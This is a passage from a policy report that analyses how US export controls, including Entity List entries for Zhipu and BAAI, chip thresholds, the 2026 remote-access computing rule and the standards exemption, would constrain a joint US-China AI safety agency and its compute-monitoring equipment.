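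Zhipu did continue with the Seoul commitments. A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) records that by November 2025 the company had published a safety framework and was putting it into practice. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, gave OpenAI the same rating. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* concludes that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, though it also describes compliance elsewhere as patchy. Neither source suggests that the listing caused the shortfall.

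The listing limits how American signatories can help. Anthropic can send Zhipu its published safety framework and discuss where the thresholds should be. But it would need a licence to send the unpublished code of a filter it uses to meet those thresholds, or to explain how it trained the filter.

That matters more as Zhipu's models improve. In August 2026 the company said that its GLM-5.3 had outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Two months earlier, the US government had restricted Mythos 5, partly because of its hacking abilities. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so American testers can download it, look for dangerous abilities and publish what they find without a BIS licence. They can also send Zhipu their scores and a plain description of any failure. But if they know of an unpublished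 way to fix the failure, they will probably need a licence to explain it to Zhipu.

### The Beijing Academy

BAAI, founded in 2018, describes itself as a non-governmental, non-profit institute. It develops AI models and holds a prominent annual conference. Its June 2024 conference included a panel of Chinese and Western experts on AI safety, where several of the Chinese speakers welcomed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues also report that Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, or deliberately attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses.

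BIS put BAAI on the list on 25 March 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) gives more specific grounds than BIS gave for Zhipu. BIS accused BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items to support China's military modernisation. It also said they had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips "for defense purposes". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), the press release for that day's 80 listings, refers to Chinese customers with close ties to the military-industrial complex. As with Zhipu, BIS published no evidence that an outsider could check.

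Unlike Zhipu's entry, BAAI's carries a "footnote 4" designation, which extends the licence requirement to certain items made outside the United States. Geopolitechs reports that Zhipu received this designation too, but Zhipu's entry in the rule does not include it. The designation mainly matters for hardware, such as chips that a foreign factory makes with American technology. A British institute could probably still send BAAI its own safety code if the code contained no American material covered by the EAR.

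BAAI said it was shocked and asked the US government to withdraw the decision, which it said had no factual basis, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. It said it had released about 200 models, which people had downloaded nearly 600 million times. *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation* (Chen) quotes BAAI as saying the listing had "seriously undermined open cooperation in global AI". BAAI also cited its part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*).

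This defence does not fully answer the charge. An institute can publish 200 models and still do confidential work for an army, and an army can use a public model. But BAAI's openness reduces what the listing can achieve, because the EAR do not cover published models and anyone can exchange them.

BIS does not have to give notice before it lists an organisation. On 24 March an American tester could have emailed BAAI an unpublished EAR99 test program without a licence. A day later the same email would have needed one, although the rule did not appear in the Federal Register until 28 March. BIS let exporters complete shipments that were already on their way to a port or destination, but that exception would not help a team halfway through a joint test.

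Observers expected both listings to damage cooperation. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted this the day after Zhipu's listing took effect. The Wire China wrote that BAAI's listing would make it harder for countries to work together against AI's risks. Singer and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the listing "could erect further barriers" to contact with BAAI's partner institutions. They also pointed to the Trump administration's emphasis on AI's opportunities and to hawkish attitudes in both countries, either of which could discourage cooperation even without a listing.

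### China's counterpart to a safety institute

BAAI belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries have set up. The association held its launch event in Paris on 11 February 2025, six weeks before BIS listed BAAI.

China had reason to want such a body. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes had ten members when it first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not among them, although some Chinese experts joined individual meetings. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) suggests that China was not a member at least partly because it had no institute.

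The association is a coalition of eight existing organisations. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget, or that it tested models itself. Its main function was to represent China abroad. An American laboratory that worked with the association would therefore be working with people from its member organisations, one of which is on the Entity List.

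The other seven appear to be unlisted. Singer and colleagues mention only BAAI's listing, and BIS published no additions from October 2025 until at least late June 2026. But BIS can add an organisation at any time, so a laboratory should check the current list before it sends anything unpublished.

In the table below, "ordinary safety material" means unpublished EAR99 information such as safeguard code, training details and engineering explanations of failures. The last column covers cases where the laboratory knows of no prohibited use and BIS has not issued a special order.

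| Member | Relevant work | On the Entity List? | What an American tester could give it without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Develops and tests models | Yes | Published reports, public weights, benchmark scores and the results of open research |
| Tsinghua University | Hosts the association's contact address; builds safety tests | Apparently not | Ordinary safety material, if the recipient does not also work for Zhipu |
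| Peking University | Academic research | Apparently not | Ordinary safety material |
| Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | Tests models; has published a framework for managing frontier risks | Apparently not | Ordinary safety material |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Helped organise the association's launch | Apparently not | Ordinary safety material |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Research on AI ethics and safety | Apparently not | Ordinary safety material, after a careful check of the institute's name and address |
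| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Tests models and works on standards | Apparently not | Ordinary safety material |
| China Center for Information Industry Development | Supports industry bodies, including in the military sector | Apparently not | Ordinary safety material, after checking who will use it and for what |

The Institute of Automation is easy to confuse with the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Shenyang Institute of Automation, a separate institute that the United States added to the Entity List in June 2022 (George Mason University, 2022). Other parts of the academy are also listed, including its Institute of Physics (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Additions of Entities to the Entity List*, 2024) and its National Time Service Center, added in September 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). None of these listings automatically covers a sister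 institute, but a laboratory should make sure that an unlisted institute does not share the material with a listed one.

A laboratory working with the China Center for Information Industry Development needs to check a different rule, Section 744.21 of the EAR, which restricts some exports to military users in China even if they are not on the Entity List. The center is under the industry ministry, and one of its arms offers testing services to the military industry and helps turn "military-civilian innovation" into products. According to the eCFR, the restriction for China covers only items named in a supplement to the regulations, so it is unlikely to stop the laboratory from sending EAR99 safety code, but it could stop it from sending some software or equipment that has a control number.

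Sending something to the association as a whole is more awkward. Suppose an American laboratory emails an unpublished explanation of a safeguard failure to the association's address at Tsinghua. The laboratory needs a licence if it knows that Tsinghua will pass the explanation to BAAI for BAAI's own use. It could instead send the explanation to Tsinghua alone, on the written condition that BAAI does not receive it. But Tsinghua might well refuse, because it would have to keep a secret from a fellow member of the body that represents China.

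The joint agency would face this problem from its first day if China chose the association as its representative. The secretariat could send benchmark scores and incident reports to all eight members, but would have to keep most unpublished American engineering from BAAI. China could avoid this by naming an unlisted member, such as Tsinghua, to receive American material, but it might see that as accepting the US government's judgement of BAAI.

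### Meetings, papers and conferences after the listings

Meetings continued after Zhipu's listing. The association launched in Paris 26 days later. *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, describes a day of talks with more than 60 specialists, including people from BAAI, the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who helped found Zhipu, spoke about the safety of future AI systems.

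On 18 July 2026, after BAAI's listing, the association held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on testing frontier AI and mutual recognition of safety standards. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that more than 70 people took part, including members of American and British delegations. The association still named BAAI as one of its founders. So the listing did not drive all Americans away from the association, but this account comes from one of the hosts. It does not say whether anyone from BAAI attended, and it gives no sign that the Americans shared unpublished technical material.

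At that meeting Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, argued for open methods, shared standards and evaluations that others can reproduce. The Entity List does little to obstruct this work, because an American laboratory can publish a test and give BAAI the same files as everyone else.

The EAR also do not cover drafts that co-authors intend to publish. An American scientist can therefore write a paper with someone at BAAI on how to red-team a model, and exchange drafts that contain unpublished technical details. The scientist must leave out confidential company information that will not be in the paper. The EAR could apply to their exchanges if they later decided not to publish.

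The same exclusion covers papers submitted to an open conference for publication, so the Entity List does not stop the organisers from accepting work by Zhipu or BAAI. An American reviewer can comment on that work, but should not use an employer's unpublished engineering to explain how to improve it. The exclusion does not cover private conversations at the conference. Organisers can adopt stricter rules than the EAR require, as Berkeley Lab has for visits and guest lectures. A conference also has to comply with the Treasury's separate financial sanctions.

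### DeepSeek and the listings that BIS held back

DeepSeek, probably China's best-known AI developer, was still not on the list in June 2026, although the interagency committee had approved its addition in 2025. *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*, a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail, says more than 100 other companies were also waiting. At least 75 of the Chinese organisations the committee had approved for listing worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models.

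A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get advanced American chips. In 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories had run a campaign to extract abilities from its Claude models to improve their own.

People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese organisations for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS replied that it uses the Entity List and its other tools every day, but did not directly explain the delay. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson urged the United States to stop politicising trade and technology.

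The pause affected the whole list. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, calculate that BIS added to the list every 35 days on average between 2018 and 2024. By 26 June 2026, BIS had gone eight months without an addition. They argue that a list that stops growing loses value because the networks that buy restricted goods keep moving to new companies.

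No listing of DeepSeek had been reported by early December 2026, and the diplomatic reasons for waiting still applied. In November BIS also extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule. The pause has not helped Zhipu and BAAI, because it stopped new listings but did not remove old ones.

BIS removed one Chinese organisation from the Entity List in November 2025, partly because of commitments to improve export compliance, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS removes entity, aliases from Entity List* (2025). Better compliance might help BAAI answer the charge that it acquired American items for military purposes. It would not answer the charge that BAAI built models and chips for defence, and Zhipu's listing rests entirely on its own research.

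The result is odd from a safety agency's point of view. An American laboratory needs a licence to send ordinary safety code to Zhipu, which signed the Seoul commitments. It can generally send the same code to DeepSeek without a licence while DeepSeek remains unlisted, even though DeepSeek had not signed the commitments by November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. The laboratory should still take the State Department official's allegation seriously, because it would need a licence if it knew that Chinese military intelligence would use the code.

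DeepSeek and Zhipu are among 17 companies that signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, which include promises to study frontier risks and share the findings publicly. A joint agency could use those commitments to start a conversation with both companies, but it would have to treat them differently when an American engineer wanted to send either one unpublished advice.

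### Military links and the cost to safety work

The US government may well be right about the military links. The committee that decides on listings includes the Defense Department and can use unpublished intelligence. Both organisations deny the allegations, but neither has published an account of its dealings with the Chinese military that would disprove them. Advanced language models also have military uses. But the public evidence is too limited to show how important either organisation is to the Chinese military, or whether its safety researchers are involved in any military work.

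If the allegations are true, there is a strong case for withholding American chips, which a military developer could use to train more capable models, but a weaker case for withholding a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents. Supporters of a complete ban can answer that safety engineering often has other uses. For example, a training method that makes a model follow its developer's instructions more reliably would also make it a more dependable military tool, and an American laboratory can't control what Zhipu does with the method after sending it.

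That answer is convincing for detailed training methods but much less so for a test of whether a model will help someone make a pathogen, and Zhipu's entry does not distinguish between the two.

The harm to safety work also differs between the two organisations. BAAI is useful mainly as a tester and host, and American specialists can find unlisted partners for both roles at Tsinghua or the Shanghai laboratory. They would lose BAAI's expertise and contacts but could still run most joint tests.

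Zhipu is much harder to replace. If GLM-5.3's successor has a dangerous flaw, Zhipu is the only company that can fix it before release, and nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them. Advice to Tsinghua would help only if Tsinghua passed it on to Zhipu, which the listing is meant to prevent. American engineers could publish the advice instead, but that might also show attackers how to exploit the flaw.

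## Chips, shared computers and inspection equipment

The joint agency would need equipment as well as information. Its shared computers would run on advanced AI chips, and its inspectors might want to leave monitoring devices in data centres. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to China, though not to send most safety code. Since 19 November 2026, they can also need one to send chips to a country like Austria if Chinese organisations will use enough of the computing power.

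### How the rules rate a chip

In 3A090, the main entry for AI chips, paragraph (a) covers the most powerful chips, (b) covers somewhat weaker ones, and (c) covers the fast memory that sits beside them. Entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain chips from (a) or (b).

BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bits per number

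The factor of 2 is there because each operation combines a multiplication and an addition. The speed is the chip's theoretical maximum without skipping zeros, and the exporter uses whichever number format gives the highest result.

For example, the standard data-centre version of Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to Nvidia's specifications. Nvidia already counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so the TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The chip is about half as fast with 16-bit numbers, which gives almost the same rating.

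A chip falls under paragraph (a) if its TPP is at least 4,800, and the H100's is more than three times that. Chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 also qualify if they have enough computing power per square millimetre. This second test makes it harder to avoid the control by replacing one large chip with several small ones. Both tests date from October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its chip controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*.

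The secretariat couldn't avoid these rules by buying its chips in Taiwan, because the EAR also cover advanced chips that foreign factories make with certain American technology. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, in AGORA, extends this coverage to chips "destined to any location worldwide". Morrison Foerster report that BIS kept the worldwide scope when it rescinded most of that rule in November.

### Chips for a testing centre in China

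Suppose China offers to host a testing centre in Shanghai and the joint agency wants American chips for it. Before January 2026, BIS would have reviewed the export licence application with a presumption of denial. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips under these limits. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, far over the limit.

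BIS can still refuse, and the exporter has to meet a long list of conditions to get a case-by-case review at all. The main ones are:

- The exports must not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity needed for them.
- The total computing power of that product shipped to China and Macau must be no more than half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
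- The chips must not be for military, military-intelligence or weapons use. No organisation on the Entity List may take part in the deal or use the chips remotely.
- The exporter must describe the buyer's security and customer checks, and name any remote users from China, Macau and six other countries.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the United States.

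The ban on listed organisations would keep the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence from using the Shanghai centre, even over the internet. If the centre rents computing power to others, it must also promise not to transfer model weights trained on the chips to any end user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Testers often retrain a model to find out what it can do without its safeguards, so the agency should name the secretariat as an end user in the application. Otherwise, the centre might need BIS's permission to send the retrained weights to Vienna.

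The January policy applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. If the secretariat bought H200s for Vienna and later wanted to move them to Shanghai, BIS would review the move with a presumption of denial, although it might have approved shipping the same chips directly from California.

Chinese organisations outside China face the same presumption. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any organisation, wherever it is located, whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or another D:5 country (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2026). Holland & Knight (2026) quote BIS confirming that this requirement still applies despite its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* adds that the requirement also covers the weaker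 chips in paragraph (b). A Chinese institute's Vienna office would therefore have more trouble getting an H200 than its head office in Shanghai. The secretariat should buy and own the agency's chips itself.

### The November 2026 rule on computing power

A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could still rent them in a third country, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long held that supplying computing power over the internet was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the new rule as a way to stop companies from using such rentals to get around the chip controls.

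The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. It requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The control covers chips in paragraphs (a) and (b) of 3A090, computers under 4A090, some related encryption products, and the associated software and technology. BIS reviews applications case by case.

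Dividing the threshold by the TPP of one chip gives the number of chips needed to reach it. The licence application instructions reproduced by CustomsMobile also calculate total TPP by adding up the individual chips. At 15,832 TPP each, it would take 758 H100s, or about 95 servers with eight chips each, to exceed the threshold of 12,000,000. With B200s, the agency would exceed it at 334 chips.

Splitting the chips between buildings doesn't necessarily keep them under the threshold. Morrison Foerster explain that BIS adds together "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole. If the secretariat gave Chinese members 600 H100s in Vienna and another 600 in Geneva, and ran the two sites as one system, their combined computing power would be about 7,000,000 TPP over the threshold.

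The agency could also need a licence for a change of use if it built a large cluster for other members and later opened it to Chinese ones. Data centres that were already above the threshold when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue the service. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, because it says they don't pose the same threat. It lists no such exemption for safety testing in its summary of the rule.

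The rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. If the agency put its cluster in Virginia, delivering the chips would involve none of these, so Chinese members could probably use any number of its chips remotely without a licence under section 744.24. They would then depend on a cluster that the US government could cut off. If the Remote Access Security Act became law, BIS could also regulate remote access directly.

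### Whether the agency or a Chinese ministry counts

It isn't clear which Chinese users count towards the threshold. BIS's summary refers to "companies" headquartered in the countries concerned, but its longer explanation uses "an entity". The law firms differ in the same way. Morrison Foerster writes "companies", and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses "entity".

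The joint agency itself would probably not count as an entity headquartered in China or as one with a parent company there. Its headquarters are in Vienna, and it has member states but no parent company. This could change if the members moved the headquarters to Shanghai.

But the agency's status isn't decisive, because BIS's explanation covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power and computing provided "for" a Chinese entity as well as to one. If the secretariat owned the cluster and a Chinese organisation sent it work, BIS could judge the arrangement by that organisation's status rather than the secretariat's.

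In ordinary language, a Chinese ministry or state research institute is an entity but not a company, while a state-owned AI business would be both. BIS's January rule barred testing laboratories controlled by "a company or other entity" headquartered in a D:5 country, which implies that some entities are not companies. A ministry could use this wording to argue that a rule about companies doesn't apply to it.

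BIS would probably reject that argument, because it justified the November rule by the danger that advanced models could support Chinese military and intelligence work. A rule with that purpose would make little sense if it restricted a Chinese video-game company but let a government institute rent unlimited computing power. The agency should plan as if the restrictions applied to both ministries and institutes.

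Chinese staff of the secretariat are in a better position, because when they run the agency's own tests, the computing is for an organisation based in Vienna. If an official on loan from Beijing ran jobs for their home ministry, the computing would be for the ministry, so the agency would need to record who requested each job and why. Anyone who wants BIS to clarify how the rule treats international organisations can ask while the rule is open for comment.

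### A cluster in Vienna, with 500 chips and then 5,000

Suppose the secretariat starts with 500 H100s and reserves half of them for Chinese members. The whole cluster has a TPP of 500 × 15,832, or 7,916,000, which is below the threshold even if Chinese members use every chip. The November rule sets no destination-based licence requirement for Austria, so an American supplier could ship the chips there without a licence, as long as it knew of no prohibited user or use.

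A cluster of this size is enough for many safety tests. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen chips could hold the model with some memory left over, and the cluster could run about 30 copies at once. The agency would need many more chips to train its own large model.

If the secretariat expanded to 5,000 H100s, again with half for Chinese members, their share would be 2,500 × 15,832 = 39,580,000 TPP, more than three times the threshold. The supplier would know about the Chinese share from the agency's published agreement, so it would need a licence before shipping. BIS might grant one, because it reviews applications case by case, but the agency could hardly order the chips until BIS decided.

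How the agency divides the cluster could affect whether Chinese members exceed the threshold, because TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how long someone uses them. If the cluster had 1,000 chips, Chinese members who always had 500 of them would stay below the threshold. If they instead had all 1,000 every other day, they would do the same amount of computing over a month, but BIS could say that they were receiving 15,832,000 TPP.

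BIS may also have to say whether the threshold applies to each Chinese organisation or to all of them together. If eight institutes shared the 2,500 chips equally, each would have just under 5,000,000 TPP, and none would exceed the threshold alone. Morrison Foerster advise data centres with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese and other D:5 customers from the rest, which suggests they expect BIS to add those customers together. The agency would take a serious risk if it relied on counting each institute separately.

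The largest cluster that the agency could safely divide equally is therefore about 1,500 H100s, with 750 (a TPP of 11,874,000) permanently assigned to Chinese members. But if a mixed team ran a joint test on the other half, that might still count as computing "for" the Chinese institutes that took part.

### Training models for weapons or military intelligence

A small cluster can still need a licence because of what its users do. BIS's policy statement of 13 May 2025 applies older rules on weapons and military intelligence to computing power, and those rules have no TPP threshold. The statement also warned Americans against supporting certain AI training.

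An exporter may need a licence to send chips to a cloud provider if it knows that the provider will train a model meant for such uses on behalf of an organisation headquartered in China or another D:5 country. A provider that already has the chips may also need a licence if it starts using them in this way. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes being aware of a high probability, so the secretariat couldn't protect itself by not asking questions.

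Asking an existing model about nerve agents isn't training it. Retraining a model to see how much it could help a weapons maker comes closer to breaching the export controls. Measuring that danger is not a weapons use, but the retrained model might be useful to a weapons programme. The secretariat should keep the retrained model's weights away from every member's staff and delete them after the test. If the secretariat gave a copy to a Chinese body that it knew did weapons work, the test's safety purpose would be no defence.

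### Monitoring devices in Chinese data centres

Inspectors may want equipment they can leave on site that shows whether anyone has interfered with it. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) compares 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI hardware and finds that those most needed for a treaty are the least developed. No device is likely to withstand a determined government, so Ansari recommends equipment that reveals tampering, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's does, over equipment designed to prevent it.

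The export rules restrict the simplest devices least. An ordinary power meter is probably EAR99, so an American company could send one to a Chinese data centre without a licence, unless a company on the US Entity List, such as Zhipu, ran the data centre. Ansari considers power monitoring ready for detecting large groups of chips, but power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

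A device that reports to Vienna would need to protect its messages. Hardware that uses strong encryption to keep data secret generally has the control number 5A002, and the matching software and technology have 5D002 and 5E002. These need a licence for China unless an exception applies. But 5A002 doesn't cover hardware that uses cryptography only to show who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. The agency could therefore have its devices sign their readings and send them unencrypted. This would also let the Chinese operator check that the devices weren't sending out company secrets. Sending readings unencrypted wouldn't work if they were sensitive, such as details of what a company was training.

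Large Chinese data centres may come under a separate rule on supercomputers in section 744.23. It restricts many ordinary computers, chips and encryption products if the exporter knows they will go into a supercomputer in China or help to run it. BIS defines a supercomputer by its speed and the space it occupies, and roughly 1,500 H100s packed closely together could qualify. A monitor built into the servers might then need a licence, even if the same monitor could go to a smaller data centre without one. It would be easier to argue that a meter on the building's power supply is separate equipment. According to the January rule in the Federal Register, BIS reviews applications under section 744.23 case by case if a foreign-made product that the section doesn't cover does the same job. An equivalent product made in Austria could therefore help an American manufacturer's application.

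US export rules may also restrict how American inspectors work with Chinese-made AI chips. On 13 May 2025, BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been made in breach of those rules, so using or servicing them could also be a violation. Counting the chips in a rack is unlikely to qualify as using or servicing them. Installing a monitor that has to control the chips might, so American inspectors should ask BIS for written permission before doing so.

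### Chip details for building the devices

The most informative monitors would count the calculations that a chip performs. Ansari describes three designs, which differ in how much an engineer would have to know about the chip.

The simplest design uses counters, already built into chips such as the H100, that record calculations, memory use and power. The agency could read many of these counters using published instructions, which the EAR don't cover. But manufacturers built the counters to help find faults, and Ansari considers this the weakest design against an operator who wants to cheat.

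In another design, a separate "guarantee processor" sits in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and checks all the instructions and data going into and out of the chip. Its builders would need details of the chip's connections, which could be controlled technology under 3E001 if unpublished. Because the enclosure would contain the AI chip, exporting the finished product to China would require a licence for an advanced chip.

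The third design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. One proposal uses 10,000 blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, which together would take up less than 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Engineers would need the chip's internal layout, which 3E001 controls, to place the blocks. An American manufacturer could add them itself without sending the layout to anyone, but Chinese specialists would then have to trust blocks they couldn't fully examine.

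None of this equipment is close to use. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and another four years to get it into enough chips.

An open design would remove part of the export problem. Some proposals would base the guarantee processor's security on OpenTitan or Caliptra, whose designs are public. Chinese engineers could generally study these designs without a BIS licence. The finished device would still be an export if it came from the United States, and the AI chip's layout would remain secret. But China could build its own copy of the security processor and compare it with the one the inspectors brought.

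## Exemptions and licences an agency could use

The best way to share unpublished safety engineering with organisations on the Entity List, such as Zhipu, is now the exemption for work on technical standards. It was created because US export controls had disrupted technical cooperation with a listed Chinese company, a problem that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took five years to fix. Other exemptions cover nuclear inspectors, chemical weapons inspectors and American officials. If no exemption applies, a laboratory has to apply for a licence.

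### Huawei and the standards bodies

BIS added Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. American and Huawei engineers were then working together in the bodies that write standards for 5G mobile networks. Engineers who argue for one design over another may have to explain unpublished technology, and American companies now needed a licence to explain it to Huawei. Within a week BIS issued a temporary general licence for the work that 5G standards required.

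The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an engineering society that publishes journals and writes standards, reacted in late May by barring Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. Chinese scientists protested, and IEEE lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. The ban was probably unnecessary, because manuscripts sent out for review were already outside the EAR.

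In June 2020 BIS replaced the temporary licence with a rule that let companies release some technology to Huawei in standards bodies. The rule did not cover other listed organisations. Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) acknowledged that American companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies because those organisations were taking part. Companies often couldn't check whether a listed organisation was present, since standards bodies generally know which country a proposal comes from but not which company. Some bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings.

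BIS widened the permission in September 2022 to organisations listed under section 744.11, the usual ground for listing. But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Relaxed to Aid Participation in Standards-Related Activities* notes that the change lifted only the Entity List's own licence requirements. Other restrictions based on users and uses could still apply, and since June 2020 BIS had added more than 400 organisations to the list under entries that cited other sections. One organisation told BIS it expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting a listed party might attend.

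In July 2024 BIS moved the permission to section 734.10, which it retitled "Patents and standards-related activity". Material that qualifies is no longer subject to the EAR, even if the recipient is on the Entity List or another BIS list of restricted users. BIS reasoned that losing American influence over standards threatened security far more than releasing some low-level technology. It added some space technology in October 2024, and the BIS text of April 2026 shows no later amendment.

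### Whether an AI safety standard would qualify

Section 734.10 defines a standard as a document that provides, "for common and repeated use", rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or for related processes and production methods. A "standards-related activity" includes developing, revising, interpreting, implementing or applying a standard, and checking whether products conform to it. Technology or software released for such an activity is outside the EAR if it meets two conditions:

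- **The item is not sensitive.** It must be EAR99, have a control number for anti-terrorism reasons only, or come under certain encryption or space entries.
- **The standard is public.** Either someone has already published it or the participants intend to publish it.

A safety standard written in the joint agency could probably qualify for the exemption. A document on how to test whether a model will help someone make a pathogen gives guidelines for a product, and testing models against it checks conformity. BIS stopped requiring a recognised "standards organization" in 2022, so the agency would not have to become one. In 2024 BIS also dropped the condition that compliance be voluntary, so member governments could make the standard compulsory. One forum BIS said the exemption should protect is the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency in which American and Russian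 aviation authorities both take part.

The second condition applies to the standard, not to everything people exchange while writing it. An American laboratory could therefore show a working group the unpublished source code of a filter to help it design a realistic test for filters. The group would publish the test but not the code. The wording of section 734.10 would allow someone from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to attend. Industry had asked BIS about confidential "plugfests", where competitors test unreleased products against each other. BIS said it agreed with most of the comments on that topic but didn't specifically discuss confidentiality, so a careful laboratory would ask BIS first.

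The agency would have to make its standards available to everyone. BIS accepts a standard that people must pay for, or join an organisation to obtain, as long as any interested member of the public can join. Only governments could join the agency, so it would need to post its standards on a public website. Publication is awkward for tests whose questions must stay secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers. The agency could publish the method and scoring rules and keep the questions in a separate file, if the published part could be used as a standard without them.

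The exemption's scope is harder to determine after the agency publishes a standard. Suppose Zhipu wants to build a filter that meets the standard, and an American engineer knows an unpublished way to do it. "Implementing" a standard is a standards-related activity, so she could argue that explaining her method is exempt. But on that reading, almost any EAR99 safety engineering could go to Zhipu once the agency had published a standard on the subject. BIS described the exemption as a "limited release" and would probably resist that reading. The engineer would take less legal risk by explaining what a clause in the standard means, or why Zhipu's model failed the conformity test.

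The exemption is also harder to override than a licence. Section 744.22(b), one of the grounds for the June 2026 order to Anthropic, covers only items subject to the EAR, so BIS could not use it to block a qualifying release to a standards group. But BIS could amend the exemption itself, and the separate ban on helping Chinese military intelligence would still apply to any Americans in the group.

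The exemption doesn't cover much of the agency's other work. It excludes hardware, the layout of AI chips, and technology for producing listed pathogens or developing intrusion software. It also excludes general exchanges of news. Several organisations had asked BIS to include discussions of emerging issues, and one complained that it was missing time-sensitive information about cyber incidents, but BIS revised the definition without adding such exchanges. An American laboratory therefore couldn't send Zhipu the unpublished fix for a safety failure just because the agency's secretariat also wrote standards.

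Standards organisations told BIS that they would have to restructure their groups and monitor members' communications to keep exempt work separate from other work. The joint agency would have the same burden. It should give each standard its own working group and files, and record which standard each disclosure was meant to support.

### Nuclear inspectors, chemical weapons inspectors and the space station

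As of August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions* contained 27 sections of standing permissions, for items such as baggage, gift parcels and medical devices, but none for an international AI body. The most relevant exception is License Exception GOV (section 740.11), which covers governments and a few international organisations.

eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* sets out its terms as of June 2026. Exporters may send goods and software to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, or to its field offices in Toronto and Tokyo, for official safeguards work. Safeguards are the checks that show whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA may take the equipment to any country if it keeps control of it or otherwise safeguards it, and it must return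 the equipment to its offices when it no longer needs it. Euratom, the European body that does similar work, has the same permission for its offices in Luxembourg.

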